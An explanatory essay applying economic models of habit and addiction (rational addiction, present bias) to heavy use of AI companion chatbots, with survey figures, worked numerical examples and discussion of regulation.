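# AI companions and heavy use: rational addiction, present bias and cue-triggered models compared

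## AI companions and what habit and addiction mean

An AI companion is a chatbot built around a lasting relationship with a character that the user picks or designs. Well-known examples are Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022. Some people chat with such products for hours a day, and economists have three main models of why someone might use any product that heavily. In the rational addiction model, the user weighs the future cost of the habit and decides that the use is worth it. In the present bias model, the user plans to use less but later gives in. In the cue-triggered model, a notification, a mood or some other cue sets off use that the user did not choose on reflection. Economists developed these models mostly to explain drug use, smoking and saving, and whether any of them fits chatbots needs to be tested.

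### Companions and assistants

The basic idea of an AI companion dates to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA. Its DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions, and people confided in it anyway. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the modern product as a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce fluent text) inside three layers: a definition of the character, a store of memories about the user, and a set of cues that make the output seem human. Court documents from 2024 list such cues at Character.AI, including typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a reply, none of which improves the answers.

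The user of a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, asks something, gets an answer and leaves. A companion chatbot recalls earlier conversations and brings up subjects unprompted. Many companions also let users choose the voice and decide whether the character may flirt, according to *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a Psychiatric Times commentary co-written by the psychiatrist Allen Frances.

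In practice, AI companions are hard to separate from general assistants, partly because assistants have become more companionable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) rated 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale of 1 to 10. That is a fast rise on such a short scale, though the exact slope should be treated with some caution because another language model did the scoring.

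Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's narrower test, in force since November 2025, requires a system to keep information between sessions to personalise its replies, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. According to Rijo, the statutes exempt systems marketed for efficiency or technical assistance, so Rijo's conclusion that function decides which products count, whatever the marketing label, is slightly too strong. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks, unprompted, how the user is coping would seem to meet all of New York's conditions, but whether the law covers it could depend on how its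 maker describes it.

### How many people use AI for company

People also use general-purpose assistants for companionship, which blurs the line further. Before a four-week trial of daily chat, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third (33%) had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who had done so in the past year, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used products designed for companionship. A study or law that covers only Replika and its competitors will therefore miss most of this behaviour.

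American surveys give very different totals depending on the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with models such as ChatGPT. A third of those users, or about 9% of adults online, consider the bot a friend. The two surveys cover nearly the same population, so most of the gap probably comes from wording. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a failing marriage might not call that companionship, while Elon's category includes people who confide in a chatbot or seek its advice on important life issues. Together,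 the surveys suggest that a few per cent of American adults use chatbots specifically for company, and perhaps a quarter have conversations with them that are partly emotional.

Use varies widely by age. In the same February survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 20% of adults under 30 used AI for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over. Among US teenagers aged 13 to 17, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found in autumn 2025 that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few weeks later, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed only US teenagers who already used chatbots for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, and found a higher share, with about 30% often using them to socialise.

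The polling company Gallup ran the widest survey of young people, questioning more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion. These users were lonelier on average, but Gallup's researchers say their data cannot show whether loneliness leads to use, use leads to loneliness, or something else explains both. Most companion users have a strong in-person friendship. Around 93% of the sample had at least one, so even if all of the remaining 7% used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friend.

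None of these figures measures heavy use, which is much less common. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that those who had used AI the previous day spent about an hour with it, for any purpose. But in the survey by Bickham and colleagues, 32% of the US teenagers agreed that they use chatbots "too much", as did 24% of the French teenagers and 17% of the Brazilian teenagers.

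The institute also found a wider gap between use and enjoyment for AI than for any other screen medium in its survey. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoy AI "a lot". Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives, and Kirk and colleagues note that people sometimes go on wanting what they like less and less. The gap could be a sign of this. It could also mean, as the institute suggests, that young people treat AI as a tool, which they may use without particularly enjoying it.

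### Habit, self-control and who bears the cost

Economists use "habit formation" to mean that using something today raises the desire to use it tomorrow. Someone who drinks coffee every morning for a month will want it more the next month than if they had never started. Habit formation is not bad in itself. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on social media, that a habit can reflect learning or an investment that benefits the user.

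A person has a self-control problem when they use more of something in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. For example, someone decides on Sunday to be asleep by eleven all week, but is still watching television at one o'clock on Monday night. The standard is the person's own earlier choice, not an outsider's opinion about the proper bedtime. Habit formation makes the problem worse, because giving in tonight also makes the urge stronger tomorrow.

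Tuesday's tiredness is an internality, a harm that people do to their later selves and fail to take into account. If a person foresaw the tiredness, gave it full weight and stayed up for a film they loved, they would still be tired, but the tiredness would not be an internality. An externality is a harm that falls on someone else, as when the television keeps a neighbour awake. Economists have long accepted externalities as a reason for regulation, and internalities extend the argument to people who harm only themselves.

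Allcott and colleagues argue that on social media, harm to users themselves (internalities) and harm to others can reinforce each other, because one person's overuse makes it harder for friends to stay away. This effect looks weaker for AI companions, since a private chat involves no other human. Harm to others would have to come through things like neglecting a partner, so the economic case for intervening probably rests mostly on internalities.

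A commitment device is a limit that people set in advance on their own later choices, such as an alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. People who expected to follow their plans would have no reason to want one, so asking for a limit shows that they expect to break those plans, and paying for one shows it more clearly.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation together with self-control problems, a definition now common among economists. Clinicians start from a different definition. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), the main reference for diagnosing mental disorders, classifies gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. A person with the disorder keeps gambling despite harmful consequences and has difficulty controlling it. The manual contains no diagnosis of social media or chatbot addiction.

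Allcott and colleagues write that the clinical features map closely onto the economic ones. That is right for difficulty with control, but the two definitions differ on harm. A diagnosis depends on harmful consequences and separates people who have a disorder from those who do not, whereas the economic definition is a matter of degree. Someone whose self-control problem adds ten minutes of use a day is slightly addicted by the economic definition but has nothing a psychiatrist would treat. Conversely, a person might lose a job over nightly role-play with a character and still plan every morning to do the same that night. That could well concern a clinician, but an economist would find no gap between plan and behaviour to measure.

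The word "addiction" is still widely used. Frances's commentary mentions emotionally dependent users who call their companions addictive, and *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) summarises three papers that apply the terms addiction or dependence to chatbots.

There is a reasonable case against treating attachment to an AI companion as a symptom of addiction. People miss their friends, think about them between meetings and feel sad when a visit ends, and nobody regards this as a disorder. If a questionnaire counts the same feelings towards a companion as symptoms, its results can't show whether the attachment is a disorder, because the scoring already treats it as one. Even attachment that grows while the pleasure fades is not necessarily a warning sign. Kirk and colleagues grant that this happens in healthy human relationships as the novelty wears off, but they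 argue that their participants showed something less benign, because the sense of being understood declined as well.

The measures of addiction are also borrowed. For their survey of about 2,000 American adults, Allcott and colleagues adapted questions from one scale for problem phone use and another for Facebook addiction. By that measure, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one marker of moderate addiction, and 41% at least one marker of severe addiction. But one of the moderate markers is checking the phone immediately on waking, which over 70% did, so it mostly describes ordinary phone use. Most participants also thought their phone made their life better.

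Research on chatbots has the same problem. Iyer describes a 2025 survey in which Xing Zhang and colleagues questioned more than 1,000 adults. Scores for chatbot dependence correlated moderately with scores for internet and smartphone dependence and only weakly with depression, and had no significant association with mental well-being. Either the condition is mild or the scale partly measures frequent use. In another of the three papers, M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yun inspected the interfaces of eight chatbots and likened the word-by-word display of replies to the graphics of a slot machine. Their argument rests on resemblance and concerns screens rather than users, and the same display appears when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula.

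Economists reply that the behaviour can be studied without a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues write that habit formation and self-control problems are well defined and can be quantified for many kinds of behaviour. Researchers can test for habit by paying people to use a product less for a few weeks, then checking whether their use stays down after the payments stop. They can test for self-control problems by offering people a tool that limits their own use, then seeing whether they take it up and how much they would pay to keep it. Neither test requires treating affection as a symptom. Allcott and colleagues classify design features in a similar way. They call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes users want to allow themselves more use.

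This answers most of the objection, partly by conceding it. A user who looks forward to the evening's talk with a Replika character, and would choose it again the next morning, is not addicted in this sense, however long the talk lasts. The reply is weakest for young users, because both the self-control test and the line between addictive and engaging features depend on comparing behaviour with a considered preference. Allcott and colleagues themselves say that adolescents may not yet have well-formed views about how much use is good for them. A fourteen-year-old who sets no limit on use may be content with it, or may never have thought about it.

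### Why the choice of model matters

Suppose three people each spend three hours a night with the same AI character. One is housebound, has considered other ways to spend the evenings, and prefers this. That is a good choice if the person understands the long-run effects, so a rule should at most ensure that they have honest information. A cap on hours would deprive them of something they value without helping them.

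Another user resolved at breakfast, as on most days, to stop after an hour, but stayed two hours longer. Those two hours are a lapse, and a limit that the user can set in the morning but cannot cancel with one tap at night would help. The third user had no plan either way. A message from the character arrived at a low moment, and from then on the user did not consider the downsides of staying. Those hours are a mistake, and a rule about such messages has the best chance of preventing them, since an offer to set a limit does little for someone already in that state. A regulator could not tell the three users apart from usage logs alone.

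## The rational addiction model of Becker and Murphy

Becker and Murphy (1988) argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that people look ahead and follow a consistent plan. A housebound user who has considered other ways to spend the evening, and still prefers three hours with an AI companion, behaves as the model assumes people in general do. Becker and Murphy's examples of addiction extend beyond drugs to work, music, television, religion and other people, so a product that imitates a person fits the theory easily. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024) notes that economists still build on the model, including in research on social media.

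### How the model works

In the model, how good an evening is depends on how much the person uses that evening and on the habit stock, the running total of past use. (Spending on everything else matters too, but leaves no habit behind.) The stock grows with use and fades with time. Aissi (2026), in *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse*, gives a day-by-day version, which in words is:

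tomorrow's stock = (1 − f) × today's stock + today's use

Here f is the share of the stock that fades in a day. If f is 0.5, someone who chats for 1.5 hours every night has a steady stock of 3, which halves each day once they stop.

The person knows this rule and chooses the path of use that maximizes total well-being over the rest of their life. Later days may count for less than earlier ones, but each day's delay reduces their weight by the same proportion. Tuesday and Wednesday therefore have the same relative weight whether the person is planning on Sunday or deciding on Tuesday night. Unless the person learns something new, Sunday's plan still looks best on Tuesday. Dragone and Raggi (2021) conclude in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* that nobody in the model should ever have a failure of self-control.

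In Becker and Murphy's model, a person considers the full price of an hour with an AI companion, which is the money charged plus the value of the hour's effects on their later life. If the companion is free, the full price is just the value of those later effects.

A harmful habit produces tolerance, so the same amount of use gives less satisfaction to someone with a larger stock of past use. It also produces reinforcement, or habit formation, in which past use increases the desire for more. A long-time user may experience both, enjoying a whole evening less than they once did but wanting the next hour more.

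Reinforcement depends on a condition called adjacent complementarity. Past use raises the value of another hour tonight, but it can also raise the full price of that hour, because extra use may do more damage when the stock is already high. Adjacent complementarity holds when the first effect is larger, so that someone who used more yesterday chooses to use more today. In Becker and Murphy's simplest version, the condition is:

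(r + 2f) × a > b

Here r is the rate at which the person discounts the future, f is again how fast the stock fades, a is how much the stock adds to the value of another hour, and b is how steeply the damage increases as the stock grows. People who care less about the future have a higher r and meet the condition more easily, so the same companion could be addictive for one person and not for another.

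### User A and the habit rule

A hypothetical lonely person, User A, has few other ways to spend the evening. After x hours with an AI companion, A's benefit from another hour is 2 − x, so it falls from 2 at the start to zero after two hours. Each hour also does A 0.5 of harm later, mostly through lost sleep. A therefore stops after 1.5 hours, when 2 − x equals 0.5. Someone who ignored the later harm would stay for two hours.

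Part of A's benefit comes from habit. Suppose that the first moments of chat are worth 1.25 plus half of last night's hours. After a night of 1.5 hours, that makes 2, as above. Subtracting the later cost of 0.5 gives a rule for A's use:

tonight's hours = 0.75 + 0.5 × last night's hours

For simplicity, the stock here fades completely in a day, so it consists only of last night's hours. Use settles at 1.5 hours, because 0.75 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5.

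Suppose the maker introduces a charge worth 0.25 an hour to A, which cuts the constant from 0.75 to 0.5. On the first night A's use falls to 1.25 hours. The smaller habit lowers it to 1.125 hours the night after, and use eventually settles at 1.0 hour. The long-run response is twice the immediate one, so anyone who measured the charge's effect after a single night would find only half the long-run effect.

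### Thresholds, cold turkey and binges

Use settles in this example because each extra hour last night adds only half an hour tonight. If it added more than an hour, small differences would grow. Under the rule "tonight's hours = 1.5 × last night's hours − 0.5", someone at exactly one hour stays there. Someone who starts at 1.2 hours goes to 1.3 and then 1.45, while someone who starts at 0.8 goes to 0.7, then 0.55, and reaches zero on the fourth night. One hour is an unstable steady state, and it works as a threshold between use that grows and use that falls to zero.

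Becker and Murphy assume that the habit's pull weakens as the stock grows, so rising use eventually levels off at a second, stable steady state. Few people stay at moderate levels, so a strongly addictive product should have many people who hardly use it and many who use it heavily. They give cigarettes and cocaine as examples, and note that drinking is spread more evenly. Usage data for companions could show the same two clusters, but this would be weak evidence for the model, because the clusters could also appear if people simply differ in how much they like chatting.

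Because of the threshold, a temporary event can also have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy mention soldiers who took up drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped after coming home, but many did not. The model can explain their continued use if their stock had passed the threshold by the time the stress ended. Similarly, a person who turns to an AI companion during a divorce could still be a heavy user years after recovering from it.

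In the model, quitting "cold turkey", or all at once, is the rational way to end a strong addiction, though it may look like the method of someone who doesn't trust their own willpower. When the link between present and future use is strong enough, an hour of use tonight is worth having only as part of a long run of such hours. A moderate amount is worse than either a lot or none, and a small change in circumstances can take a person from a lot to none. The person accepts a few painful weeks in exchange for a larger gain later.

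Becker and Murphy add a second stock to explain binges. In their example of overeating, the eating habit builds up and fades quickly, while weight changes slowly and makes further eating less attractive. The habit increases eating until the added weight discourages it. Then eating falls, the habit fades, and the cycle starts again once enough weight has been lost. For a companion user, accumulated lost sleep or neglected work might have the same effect as weight. Aissi also describes versions with a single stock in which random shocks produce relapses and cycles of abstinence and bingeing.

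Makers can lengthen a binge by slowing the build-up of fatigue, the second stock. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) identifies repetitive content as a main cause of fatigue among users of short-video apps. It adds that a platform could use this knowledge to schedule content that keeps people coming back without burning them out.

### Why an expected change alters use today

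The model's best-known prediction is that people respond to expected changes before they happen. User A's example shows why. An hour of chat tonight does A 1.25 worth of harm tomorrow, whatever A does then, but it also makes each hour of chat tomorrow worth 0.5 more. A expects to chat for 1.5 hours tomorrow and so gains 0.75, which leaves the net later harm of 0.5 used above.

Suppose that the maker announces tonight that the charge of 0.25 an hour will start tomorrow. A will chat less tomorrow, so the habit formed tonight will be worth less, and the net cost of an hour tonight goes up. If tomorrow's own later cost stays at 0.5, A's choices satisfy two equations:

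2 − tonight's hours = 1.25 − 0.5 × tomorrow's hours

tomorrow's hours = 0.5 + 0.5 × tonight's hours

The solution is 1 hour 20 minutes tonight and 1 hour 10 minutes tomorrow. User A cuts tonight's use by ten minutes even though it is still free. A user who ignored the future would stay for two hours tonight with or without the announcement.

### Tests on cigarettes, milk and soap

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this pattern in smoking. They found that people tended to smoke more when past and future prices were lower, as the model implies. The long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response, much like User A's.

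The standard test that grew out of this work relates consumption in one year to price and to consumption in the years before and after. A positive link with the following year counts as evidence that people look ahead. But when people buy something in steady amounts, their consumption in any year will resemble that of the years before and after. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, ran the test on Canadian data and found that milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations produced the same false positives whenever consumption changed slowly from year to year, or when prices depended even slightly on demand.

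Dragone and Raggi defend the theory and argue that the test was flawed. They reanalyzed the same Canadian data, using next year's price in place of next year's consumption. Cigarettes passed, with a coefficient on the future price of −0.140 and a standard error of 0.015, while milk, eggs and oranges failed. This test is an improvement, but the result for milk is weak evidence. Its coefficient was 0.285, about twice the size of the one for cigarettes, and milk failed only because the estimate was so imprecise (the standard error was 0.169). A few decades of annual national figures are too little data to show that milk drinkers ignore the future.

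These studies also all have to assume that buyers knew roughly what prices would be a year later. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, found that implausible and ran an experiment that controlled what people expected. They gave households in rural West Bengal soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded each use. A lottery decided which households would hear, two months ahead, that a monitoring service was coming. Those households washed their hands 39% more than households that were not expecting it, and the gap widened as the date approached. Other households earned tickets for washing, which they could exchange for household goods. Those that expected the reward to triple washed no more than those that did not. The researchers explain that the tripling itself raised washing by only 8%, so there was little to prepare for.

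This is the clearest evidence that people can anticipate their own habits, and the published version, *Rational Habit Formation* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022), keeps the main finding. But these families were building a habit they wanted, with help from outsiders. It is much less clear that people show the same foresight about a pastime that is pleasant now but bad for them later, and experiments with social media users suggest that they largely overlook habit formation.

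Even clear evidence that smokers take the future into account would not show that they stick to their plans. Dragone and Raggi note that Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi added self-control problems to the model in 2001 and found that smokers in it still respond to announced tax rises. The cigarette results do count against the idea that smokers ignore the future completely.

### When a companion is the best option available

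Critics have complained that the model makes addicts out to be happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, such as a death or a divorce, and that they would be even unhappier without the addictive good. This fairly describes User A, who may be miserable and still be right to spend the evening with an AI companion.

There is some evidence that companions ease loneliness on the night they are used. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment, reported by De Freitas and colleagues in 2024, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, partly because people felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that companions did better than YouTube, journaling or a task-based assistant. It also describes a study in which daily texting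 with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. For User A, the comparison with YouTube is probably more relevant, since few lonely people have a stranger who will text them every day.

The evidence over longer periods is less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through reduced human contact, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that giving up AI made people less lonely. The first result could partly reflect the kind of person who keeps using a companion. The second is harder for the model to explain, because if A's choice is the best one available, taking it away should leave A worse off overall. A could still be choosing well, but only if A knows about the extra loneliness later and the comfort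 tonight is worth it.

### What the model leaves for regulation

If A does know, a limit on hours can only make A worse off. A one-hour cap would remove the last half hour, in which A's benefit exceeds the later harm by an amount that falls steadily from 0.5 to zero. A loses 0.125 a night.

But suppose A believes the later harm is 0.5 an hour when it is actually 1.0. A should then stop after one hour, and the last half hour does 0.125 more harm than good. The same cap would now help A by as much as it hurt before. Accurate information would do better than the cap in both cases, because it changes A's behaviour only when A was mistaken. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that health information had reduced cigarette consumption per head by 34% within 11 years of the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. Smokers evidently cared about the future to some degree, though people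 who gave it only half its proper weight would also have cut down.

No existing warning about companions has that much research behind it. A regulator who accepted the model would first study how heavy use affects people over several years, and require companies to share the data needed.

The model also allows for a tax or limit to address externalities, such as the evenings A's partner or child spends alone, but not one based on the effects of A's use on A.

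Minors are a harder case for the theory than its supporters sometimes allow. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) compared groups of smokers and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically. Becker and Murphy had interpreted the evidence on young people differently, noting that smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975. Both could be right, since someone can react to health news and still give the future too little weight.

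The model cannot say that a person cares too little about the future, because the concept of rationality that Becker and Murphy use, which they call weak, allows people to ignore the future altogether. A fourteen-year-old who cares nothing about being thirty is rational by this standard. The case for protecting that fourteen-year-old has to rest on something outside the model, such as the view that a child's indifference should not bind the adult they become. Becker and Murphy's account of thresholds makes this protection more urgent, because they give teenage peer pressure as an example of a temporary event that can cause permanent addiction.

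### Regret and failed attempts to quit

The model's main difficulty is that many addicts say they wish they had never started, and many try repeatedly to stop. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, ask why people knowingly do destructive things that they often feel powerless to control without costly therapy. Someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls a companion app does not appear to be following a consistent plan, as the model assumes.

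Becker and Murphy explain failed attempts to quit by arguing that quitting is costly and that people don't know in advance which method will suit them. A smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fail each time before finding one that works. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't, and argue that both will act once the benefits exceed the costs. This explains repeated failure by someone who tries a new method each time, but it does little to explain someone who deletes and reinstalls the same app every week.

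Orphanides and Zervos (1992), in *Rational addiction with learning and regret*, offer a better account of regret. In their model, an addictive good harms some people much more than others, and people can learn whether they are susceptible only by using it. Everyone starts with a guess and revises it sensibly as they use the good. Some discover that they are susceptible only after they have built up a large stock, and they regret having started even though each decision was reasonable at the time. The people most at risk are those who are susceptible but were confident that they were not. The model seems to fit companions well, because they are so new that almost nobody has long experience that a first-time user could learn from.

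Learning explains regret about starting better than it explains repeated relapse, because by the fifth failed attempt to quit a person should know their own tendencies. Bose and Makris (2010), in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption*, try to explain repeated relapse by assuming that cravings come at random and that people do not fully understand what causes them. Under these assumptions, providing information is again the most useful policy. Orphanides and Zervos (1998), in *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour*, instead assume that past use makes people care less about the future, so an addict's apparent disregard for the consequences results from the addiction.

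These extensions can reproduce much of what addicts do, but they weaken the case for leaving people alone. If users learn their susceptibility too late, or never understand their cravings, they are making mistakes that somebody might help them avoid. The extensions also don't explain why people want commitment devices. People who know more about their susceptibility might use less, but they have no reason to pay for a lock on the app as long as they trust their later choices.

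## The present-bias model: planning to stop and carrying on

People pay for a lock on an app because they expect to want more time on it tonight than they think wise this morning. The present-bias model explains this by changing one assumption of the rational addiction model. Present-biased users discount each day of delay as Becker and Murphy's users do, but they also apply an extra discount to every day after today.

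### The beta–delta formula

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it to self-control in the 1990s. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, writes it out term by term:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here U is how good a plan looks today, u₀ is today's well-being, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. Delta (δ) is the ordinary discount for each day of delay and is usually just below 1. Beta (β) is the present bias. If beta is 1, the model discounts the future just as the rational model does. If beta is 0.5 and delta is close to 1, a harm tomorrow or next month counts for about half as much as the same harm today.

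Suppose beta is 0.5 and delta is 1. An extra hour of chat on Tuesday night would bring 0.75 units of pleasure and cause 1 unit of tiredness on Wednesday. On Monday both lie in the future, so the person halves both, compares 0.375 with 0.5, and plans to skip the hour. By Tuesday night the pleasure is in the present and counts in full, while the tiredness still counts for half. The person now compares 0.75 with 0.5 and keeps chatting, despite having learned nothing new since Monday.

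### User B

User B, another hypothetical person, gets the same benefit from an AI companion as User A, so after x hours another hour is worth 2 − x. Each hour causes B 1.0 of later harm, twice as much as it causes A, and B's beta is 0.5. In the morning, B plans to stop when 2 − x equals 1, which is after one hour. At night, B counts only half the harm and stops when 2 − x equals 0.5, which is after 1.5 hours.

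In the morning, B values an evening of x hours at x − x²/2, the total benefit minus the total harm. The planned hour would have been worth 0.5 and the actual evening is worth 0.375, so the lapse loses B a quarter of the planned value. B is still better off than with no companion, and a ban would do B more harm than the lapse does. But if the harm were 2.0 an hour, B would plan not to chat, chat for an hour anyway, and end the night 0.5 worse off than without the app.

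A and B both chat for 1.5 hours, but the one-hour cap that costs A 0.125 a night would gain B exactly as much.

### Naive and aware users

How B fares over time depends on whether B expects to lapse. Naive users believe every morning that they will keep to the plan that night, so a naive B sees no use for a lock that limits use to one hour. Aware users know that they won't keep to it, so an aware B would give up as much as 0.125 a night for such a lock, provided the loss also comes later.

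O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, worked out what each type does with a habit-forming product when their only choice is whether to use it in each period. One of their examples is easy to apply to companions. The first month with a character, just after a breakup, is worth 8, and every later month is worth 1. Anyone who used the companion last month is 3 worse off this month if they carry on and 12 worse off if they stop, because they miss it. A month without it ends the habit. Beta is 0.5 and delta is 0.9 a month.

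A person without present bias never starts, because the benefit now is 8 and the discounted cost of quitting next month is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. A naive person considers the same plan, to quit after one month, but halves the later cost to 5.4 and so starts. In the second month, quitting costs 12 immediately. Carrying on costs 2 that month, and quitting the month after seems to cost 5.4, for a total of 7.4. The naive person therefore puts off quitting, faces the same choice every month, and never quits. Judged in advance, without present bias, starting and never quitting is worth −10.

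The aware person foresees all this. Starting means losing 2 a month indefinitely, which counts as 9 after discounting. That is more than 8, so they stay away without any lock.

Awareness can also lead to more use. If every month of use, including the first, is worth 1.7, O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person never starts, because they expect to quit and the pain of quitting puts them off. The aware person never stops, because they expect to use the product next month whatever happens, so abstaining now seems pointless. O'Donoghue and Rabin think such fatalism is uncommon, since the appeal of most addictive products fades with age or as a crisis passes, and someone who can hold out until then has a reason to try. They conclude that self-control problems plausibly cause severe addiction only in people who are at least partly unaware of them.

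Present bias changes the rational model's account of people who take up a habit after a divorce or a death. In the simplest case, where the crisis lasts one period, the resulting addiction can hurt a person without present bias no more than the crisis would have. With beta at 0.5 and delta at 0.9, O'Donoghue and Rabin's formulas give a limit of twice that pain for a person aware of their bias and 11 times for a naive one. Nearly all of the naive person's potential loss comes from never getting round to quitting.

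Most people are probably partly aware of their present bias, as the social media users studied by Allcott and colleagues were. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that such a person may pass up a good option because they intend to take a better one, which they never do. A companion user who keeps planning to delete the app may never set a one-hour limit. People can also choose limits that are too weak. In the savings experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55% defaulted and lost money.

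The best evidence of naivety about an addictive product comes from young smokers. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, cite a US survey in which 56% of high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

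### Instant replies and delayed costs

AI companions fit the present-bias model because their rewards are immediate and most of the harm is delayed. A character answers within seconds at one in the morning, when friends are asleep. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 334 Reddit entries by people describing their own addictive use, and traces much of the appeal to getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort. The effects of lost sleep appear the next day, and those of neglected friendships over months. Quitting reverses the order, because the person misses the character tonight and gets the friends back much later. Present bias therefore both lengthens the evening's session and delays quitting.

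Many users describe plans that fail in this way. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) read 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 60 posts the writers were frustrated that they couldn't stop, in 24 they described losing relationships or becoming more isolated, and in 15 they had quit and come back. Shen and colleagues found symptoms of addiction in 197 entries, 45 of which mentioned relapse. One writer downloaded the app again every time they deleted it.

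Both teams searched for posts about addiction or dependence, so these counts can't show how common the problem is. Not every heavy user in these posts resembles User B. One teenager asked whether spending a lot of time on the site was really bad if it brought joy, which is a question User A might ask.

In the rational model, attempts to quit fail because people are still learning. This explanation looks weak for smokers too. Gruber and Kőszegi report that US smokers tried to quit every eight and a half months on average, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. They grant that learning could explain some of this, but find it implausible that people learn so slowly.

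### Present-biased people also react to future prices

Economists long took a response to future prices as support for rational addiction. Gruber and Kőszegi began by improving the test. State legislatures often pass a cigarette tax rise a month or more before it takes effect, so smokers can know about it in advance. Using US birth records, which note how much each mother smoked, Gruber and Kőszegi found that smoking fell after a tax rise was passed but before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in the same months, presumably because people were stocking up. The fall in smoking was 2.3 times its standard error, which is evidence against complete disregard for the future but too imprecise to support a finer conclusion.

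They then added beta to Becker and Murphy's model and found that it makes the same prediction, again because people expect to have less use for the habit, but the response is weaker. If an announced charge makes an hour of chat tonight cost 0.1 more later, User A will stop six minutes sooner and User B three minutes sooner, so both pass the test.

The size of the response to a price rise might distinguish the models, even though its direction cannot. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's simplified model, with a yearly delta of 0.95, a permanent price rise should affect a consistent person 20 times as strongly as a rise lasting one year. The two can have the same effect on a naive smoker, who always plans to quit soon and so sees only near-term prices as relevant. In Becker, Grossman and Murphy's estimates, the ratio is between 1.17 and 1.35. If smokers are consistent, these results imply that they discount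 the future at an absurdly high 56% to 223% a year. Becker and his colleagues blamed coarse data, and they may be right, but naive present bias explains the pattern without such extreme impatience.

### Taxing the harm people do to themselves

The rational model justifies taxing only harm to others, but if people are present-biased, the best tax also covers part of the internality. User B ignores 0.5 of harm an hour, so a charge of 0.5, with the revenue returned to users as a lump sum, would make B stop after exactly one hour.

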